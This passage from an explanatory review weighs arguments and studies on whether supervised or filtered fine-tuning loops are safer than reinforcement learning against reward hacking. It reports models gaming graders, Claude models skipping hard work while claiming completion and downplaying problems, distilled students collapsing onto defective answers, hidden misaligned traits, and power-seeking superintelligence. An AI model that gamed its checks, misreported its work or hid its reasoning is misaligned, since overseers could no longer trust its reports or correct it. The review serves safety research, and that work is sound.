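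None of these studies compares hacking under a supervised loop and under reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward or at equal KL divergence from the same starting model. Without that comparison, a lower hacking rate under the supervised loop might just reflect less optimization. *Countdown-Code* would be an easy place to run it, because the true reward there is exact. A researcher could start from one contaminated checkpoint, continue training one copy with GRPO and another with repeated filtered fine-tuning, and plot each copy's hacking rate against proxy reward and KL divergence. Running the comparison once with fresh samples at every step and once with large, older batches would also show whether any difference came from the loss or from the age of the data.

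## Arguments over whether these methods are safer

Without a matched experiment, the claim that these methods are safer than reinforcement learning rests mostly on argument. AI safety researchers have debated it since at least 2022, largely in online essays and the discussions under them. Some arguments concern the loss, others the source of the data or the number of rounds, and people on opposite sides often address different factors.

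### Imitating people who score well

An early argument for return conditioning, from 2022, relies on an analogy with image generation. Adjusting an image to maximize the probability a classifier assigns to "cat" produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model trained on captioned pictures and prompted for a cat draws a normal one. By analogy, optimizing a policy against a score should produce strange behavior that happens to score well, while a decision transformer trained on human attempts and conditioned on a high return should act like a person performing well.

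Proponents claim three advantages for such a policy. First, it doesn't act during training, so a cleaning robot doesn't have to break vases to learn that they are fragile. This advantage comes from training on a fixed dataset rather than from the supervised loss, so offline reinforcement learning has it too. Second, the policy inherits values that the reward omits, provided that people supplied the data. If those people walked around the vases, a policy that stays close to the data will too, even if the reward doesn't count broken vases. Third, the policy rarely does anything new, so it is unlikely to invent ways to cheat, though it is also unlikely to invent better solutions. This third advantage requires both using human data and fitting the policy only once.

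Proponents acknowledge that bad behavior may be very close to good behavior. For example, a coding agent that cheats by looking up the original patch in the version history may differ from an honest one by a single command. They also acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs could lead to unfamiliar behavior, but they note that image models given nonsense prompts still drew ordinary pictures. They count this as weak evidence that such models at least fail predictably.

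The policy is also limited to roughly the ability of the best people in the data. To get past that limit, the 2022 proposal calls for further training on the model's own attempts, with the acknowledged risk that cheating could then come to look both normal and high-scoring. The hope is that new behavior would appear slowly and hesitantly, so that people could penalize the first signs of it. Another suggestion in the proposal is to draw a fixed share of every batch, such as half, from the original human data.

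Whether this works depends on how the operator sets the target. The proposal favors asking for a high percentile of recent returns, which resembles a quantilizer, over weighting by the exponential of the reward. But a percentile target rises as the policy improves. Suppose the model hacks in 0.1% of attempts, and hacks outscore everything else. Asking for the top 5% of returns makes hacks up to 20 times as likely in each round, so the rate could rise to 2%, then 40%, then 100%. If people who never hack supply half of each batch, the rate rises more slowly at first, to 1% and then 10%, but still reaches 100% in the third round.

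The approach is also limited to tasks that people can already perform safely, even if badly. Running a company qualifies, but managing an automated power grid may not. Training on human ratings requires less, since people only have to be able to judge the result.

### Asking for a good rating

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a reward model on human judgments and then optimizes a language model against it. Another argument from 2022 is that conditioning the language model on a rating in the prompt is preferable.

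One reason is that reinforcement learning steers toward the highest-scoring text, while a conditioned model is trained to reproduce the whole range of text that earned the requested rating. That variety helps a user who wants several candidates to choose from. A KL penalty can remove this difference between the objectives. With pass/fail ratings, as the penalty coefficient β falls toward zero, the optimal policy for penalized reinforcement learning approaches the base policy conditioned on passing, which is the same policy that conditioning on a pass would ideally produce.

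The other reason is that an operator can ask for a rating that is high but that people regularly earn, which exploits the raters less than a policy with the highest possible score would. This benefit depends on the rating requested, and a more extreme request exploits the raters more. Proponents of this argument accept that the problem lies in the highest-scoring policies themselves, whichever method finds them. They also accept that performance tends to be worse, because predicting text at every rating is harder, and that variety matters less for an agent that acts in the world.

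### Searching for the rater's mistakes

The May 2025 essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* comes closest to defending the supervised loss itself. It describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater. If exploiting a flaw in the ratings is no harder than doing the job properly, the learner will almost certainly exploit it. Supervised training has no such contest. A capable model trained on a dataset of 99% good behavior and 1% bad should behave well about 99% of the time, because the loss doesn't reward seeking out the bad 1%.

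The essay recommends including labeled examples of good and bad behavior in *pretraining*, the initial training on a very large body of text, and then prompting the model for good behavior. In the discussion, its author gives a general recipe for replacing reinforcement learning. A developer turns the rater into a judge of whether behavior is good enough, uses it to label a large set of attempts, trains the model on all of them with their labels, and then asks the model for "good" behavior.

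This recipe has an advantage over online reinforcement learning because the judge only has to be accurate on attempts in the dataset, not on anything a learner might invent. But the advantage comes from the fixed dataset, and the essay itself says that offline reinforcement learning gives the learner less room than online. The judge's mistakes also remain in the labels. If the developer then collects and labels new attempts from the trained model, the judge has to be accurate on behavior that its own mistakes helped produce.

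A critic replied that for some tasks no dataset of attempts exists, such as founding a company on an idea nobody has had. The author suggested training on a founder's recorded thoughts, messages and decisions, and the critic answered that Jeff Bezos founded Amazon without any such dataset. The critic also proposed beating every human at a chess variant where rooks and bishops move at most four squares, a test that seemed to require reinforcement learning. Another commenter pointed out that an old chess engine with edited rules would pass. That engine gets its strength from search, so the example shows that a system can surpass its data without reinforcement learning, but not that it can do so without optimization.

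### How much a reward leaves open

In 2024, one participant asked whether a model of a given capability would be safer if its developers used as little reinforcement learning as possible. One answer was that whether a method is called reinforcement learning matters less than how tightly training constrains the solution.

The answer compares two ways of training a two-legged robot. One rewards the robot only after it climbs a mountain 15 kilometers away, while the other scores the placement of every toe. If the first method ever succeeded, the robot might have found a way to launch itself across the simulation instead of walking. The second leaves much less room for unexpected behavior, although both are reinforcement learning. An untrained robot would almost never reach the mountain, so successful systems rely on other guidance, such as a pretrained model or the rules of a game.

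The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning offers on the order of a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining does. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, so long tasks can yield less than one bit per million tokens generated. This limits how much new behavior rewards can build, but it does little to stop them from amplifying behavior the model already has. Turning a hack that occurs in 1% of attempts into one that occurs every time takes only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

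A critic objected that training can have enough structure to succeed and still produce results that surprise its designers. An example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by planning with a model it had learned itself. Nobody could predict its chess strategies from its source code. The defender agreed, and said that the right thing to measure is how much freedom the training leaves the optimizer.

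The loss can be a misleading guide to how tightly training constrains a model. Filtered fine-tuning and behavior cloning on human work use the same loss, which gives the network a target for every token. In behavior cloning a person chose every step, whereas in filtered fine-tuning the model wrote the tokens itself and the only outside information is one verdict on the whole attempt.

### Imitating a policy that had a reward

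Another reply to the 2024 question was that a developer could train a policy by reinforcement learning and then train a second network to imitate it. The second network never receives a reward, but there is no reason to expect it to behave any better than the first. Its behavior depends on the source of its training data, so it can inherit good properties too. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised training on text from a reinforcement learning run caused less forgetting than supervised training on ordinary fine-tuning data.

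Imitation can reintroduce reward hacking even when the teacher doesn't cheat. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores them by how likely it would have been to write them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student's initial answers into ten groups by the teacher's score. In one setup, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers, but in another, the teacher gave high scores to rare, defective answers, and training amplified them until the student collapsed. Two other teachers caused a similar failure. Masking the defective answers let the student recover, and starting from a student with cleaner outputs avoided the collapse. Although the goal was to match the teacher, training on the student's own samples turned the teacher's score into a proxy reward.

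### Comparing models of equal capability

The most direct argument against avoiding reinforcement learning is that developers may then need a smarter underlying model to reach the same level of usefulness. Much of the risk may come from how smart that model is, so avoiding reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than using it. A useful agent also needs some abilities that people worry about, such as knowing what it can and can't do, and some kind of training has to supply them.

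On this argument, two kinds of reinforcement learning should still be avoided. One produces strategies that people wouldn't think of and can't follow, and the other rewards outcomes through a scoring process that the model actually exploits a meaningful share of the time. Ratings from a person who reads the whole attempt are a smaller concern, though they can still encourage flattery. A further prediction is that companies will do too little of the safer kinds, because high-quality human review is expensive and building a larger model is easier.

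Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both since superseded, often skipped the harder parts of large tasks, claimed to have finished and played down problems. It attributes this mainly to how graders scored hard-to-check work during reinforcement learning. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and the essay gives about a 70% chance that the behavior will be greatly reduced within a year. A fine-tuning loop that filtered outputs with the same graders would keep the same polished, incomplete reports, so the criticism applies more to the reward than to the update method.

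*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from December 2024, takes the other side, arguing that models trained only to predict text are under little pressure to exceed human ability or plan far ahead, and that people can read their reasoning. It says that rewards for solving hard problems change all of this because they encourage whatever reasoning leads to the right answer, including reasoning that hides information from human readers. The essay accepts light training on human feedback that adds little capability.

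A commenter replied with an example of two models that are equally good at modular arithmetic. The larger one learned by supervised training to give the answer immediately. The smaller one couldn't do that, but learned through reinforcement learning to write out its steps. An overseer can read the smaller model's steps and insert errors to check whether the answer depends on them, while the larger model remains a black box. For a given level of capability, the commenter therefore preferred the weaker model trained with reinforcement learning.

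The essay's author rejected comparing the methods at equal capability, arguing that the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level of capability. On that view, it is an advantage if methods without reinforcement learning produce weaker systems. Both positions can be right, because one is about how to build a model of a given strength and the other is about how strong a model to build. The person who asked the 2024 question raised a further problem for restraint. If researchers find a way to reach high capability without reinforcement learning, someone else can add reinforcement learning afterward and make the system even more capable.

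The arguments on either side give little reason to think expert iteration is safer. It keeps reasoning because the final answer passed, so it can favor misleading reasoning for the same reason that reinforcement learning can.

### What fresh samples add

How much capability a developer gives up is partly an empirical question. Swamy et al. studied it with language models that learned to write summaries from human preferences. In theory, fitting the policy directly to the preferences should give the same result as training a reward model first, if the policy and the reward model can represent the same functions. A model's own samples contain no new human judgments, so they can't add information.

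The experiment used the same direct alignment loss and changed only the data. The offline version trained on the original human preferences. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same preferences, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and online training won more of them. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data changed.

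Swamy et al. tested several explanations for why online training helps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved results, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimization easier. Online training still helped when all the preference data came from a single model, so the benefit doesn't require a more varied dataset for the reward model. The explanation that best fit their results was a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that checking an output is easier than producing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

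The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when writing is hardly more complex than judging. Online training gained about one point at most on two-word summaries, where this is the case. It gained nothing when the score measured word overlap with a human-written reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference, and a model that knew it could write it out.

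This means that what developers lose by avoiding reinforcement learning comes mostly from the data. They can recover the gain with a supervised loss, but only by using a reward model to choose among fresh samples. The gain should also be largest where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with software that has good tests. The developers who would lose the most by training on a single fixed dataset are therefore often the ones with a score that a model could game.

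Human or teacher data can sometimes narrow the gap between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that plain supervised fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning on new variations of a task if the training data are suitable. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning works better for training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Supervised training often lowered their science and mathematics scores, and its safety gains varied with the dataset and model family. Reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning ability better, without needing high-quality reference answers. Avoiding it can therefore reduce safety as well as capability.

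### Goals that form inside the network

Supervised training determines a network's behavior on its training data more directly than it determines the reasons for that behavior. If every demonstrated patch both fixes the bug and pleases the reviewer, a network whose internal goal is to fix bugs would have the same loss as one whose goal is to please reviewers. The two would behave differently only when a broken patch looks convincing, which no demonstration covers.

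One reply to *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that a dataset of actions people like has much the same content as the answers raters would reward, so a network could learn to agree with people and flatter them from either one. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* responds that training a network to predict doesn't add a goal, because the network copies the goals of the people in the data, and that if the copy is inaccurate, the developer needs more data and more varied data. It concedes that the data don't determine what the network should do in situations very different from those they cover.

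A network can also learn things that aren't apparent from the content of its training data. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model told to be evil wrote lists of numbers. Training on the lists led to misaligned behavior on unrelated tasks, although the training data didn't include the harmful instruction. The lists often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but didn't describe the behavior that followed.

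None of this shows that reinforcement learning is better in this respect, since it also does not determine a model's internal goals. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from November 2025, repeats its author's early 2024 estimates of a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretrained models would by itself cause a catastrophic alignment problem, and a 20–25% chance that large amounts of outcome-based reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks would cause one. These are personal judgments, and they treat supervised training as less dangerous but still not safe.

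A prompt can also turn a model trained only to predict into an agent. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* noted that users would soon ask such a model to predict what an intelligent agent would do to reach some goal. If the model's output controls real actions, an accurate prediction of a power-seeking agent has the same effects as the agent would. An operator using return conditioning makes a similar request when they ask for a return that only a ruthless policy would earn.

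### Going beyond the people in the data

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence, argues that an AI system can do difficult things in two ways. It can imitate people, in which case it is about as ruthless as they are. Or it can search for actions that bring about a desired outcome, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do, in which case it is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. The essay attributes most of the abilities of today's language models to imitation, and argues that only search can lead far beyond human knowledge.

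The author illustrates this by imagining millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, selection by results would gradually replace the influence of the original human data. Selecting ideas this way is the outer loop of expert iteration on a very large scale. Because the argument depends on the number of rounds, it would hold even if every update were a supervised fit.

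A commenter objected that people also learn from results and have social instincts that keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A good enough imitation of people might include the way they learn and those instincts. The author answered that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of study, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to a completely new subject. Discoveries by today's models don't settle whether imitation is enough, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) adds that the training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model pushed to that level has to extrapolate how a well-behaved superintelligence would act.

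Commenters also disagree about how much selection it would take to undo what a model learned from people. One optimist wrote that human text gives models a strong tendency toward decent behavior, that reinforcement learning selects only slightly against it, and that developers can also monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* responds that some tasks may reward acquiring power directly. Every model that scores well on them would then have to seek power, however decent the starting point. Supervised loops do not strengthen the optimist's case, because six rounds of best-of-10 can make a behavior up to a million times as likely, enough to make something the original model did once in a million attempts its usual behavior.
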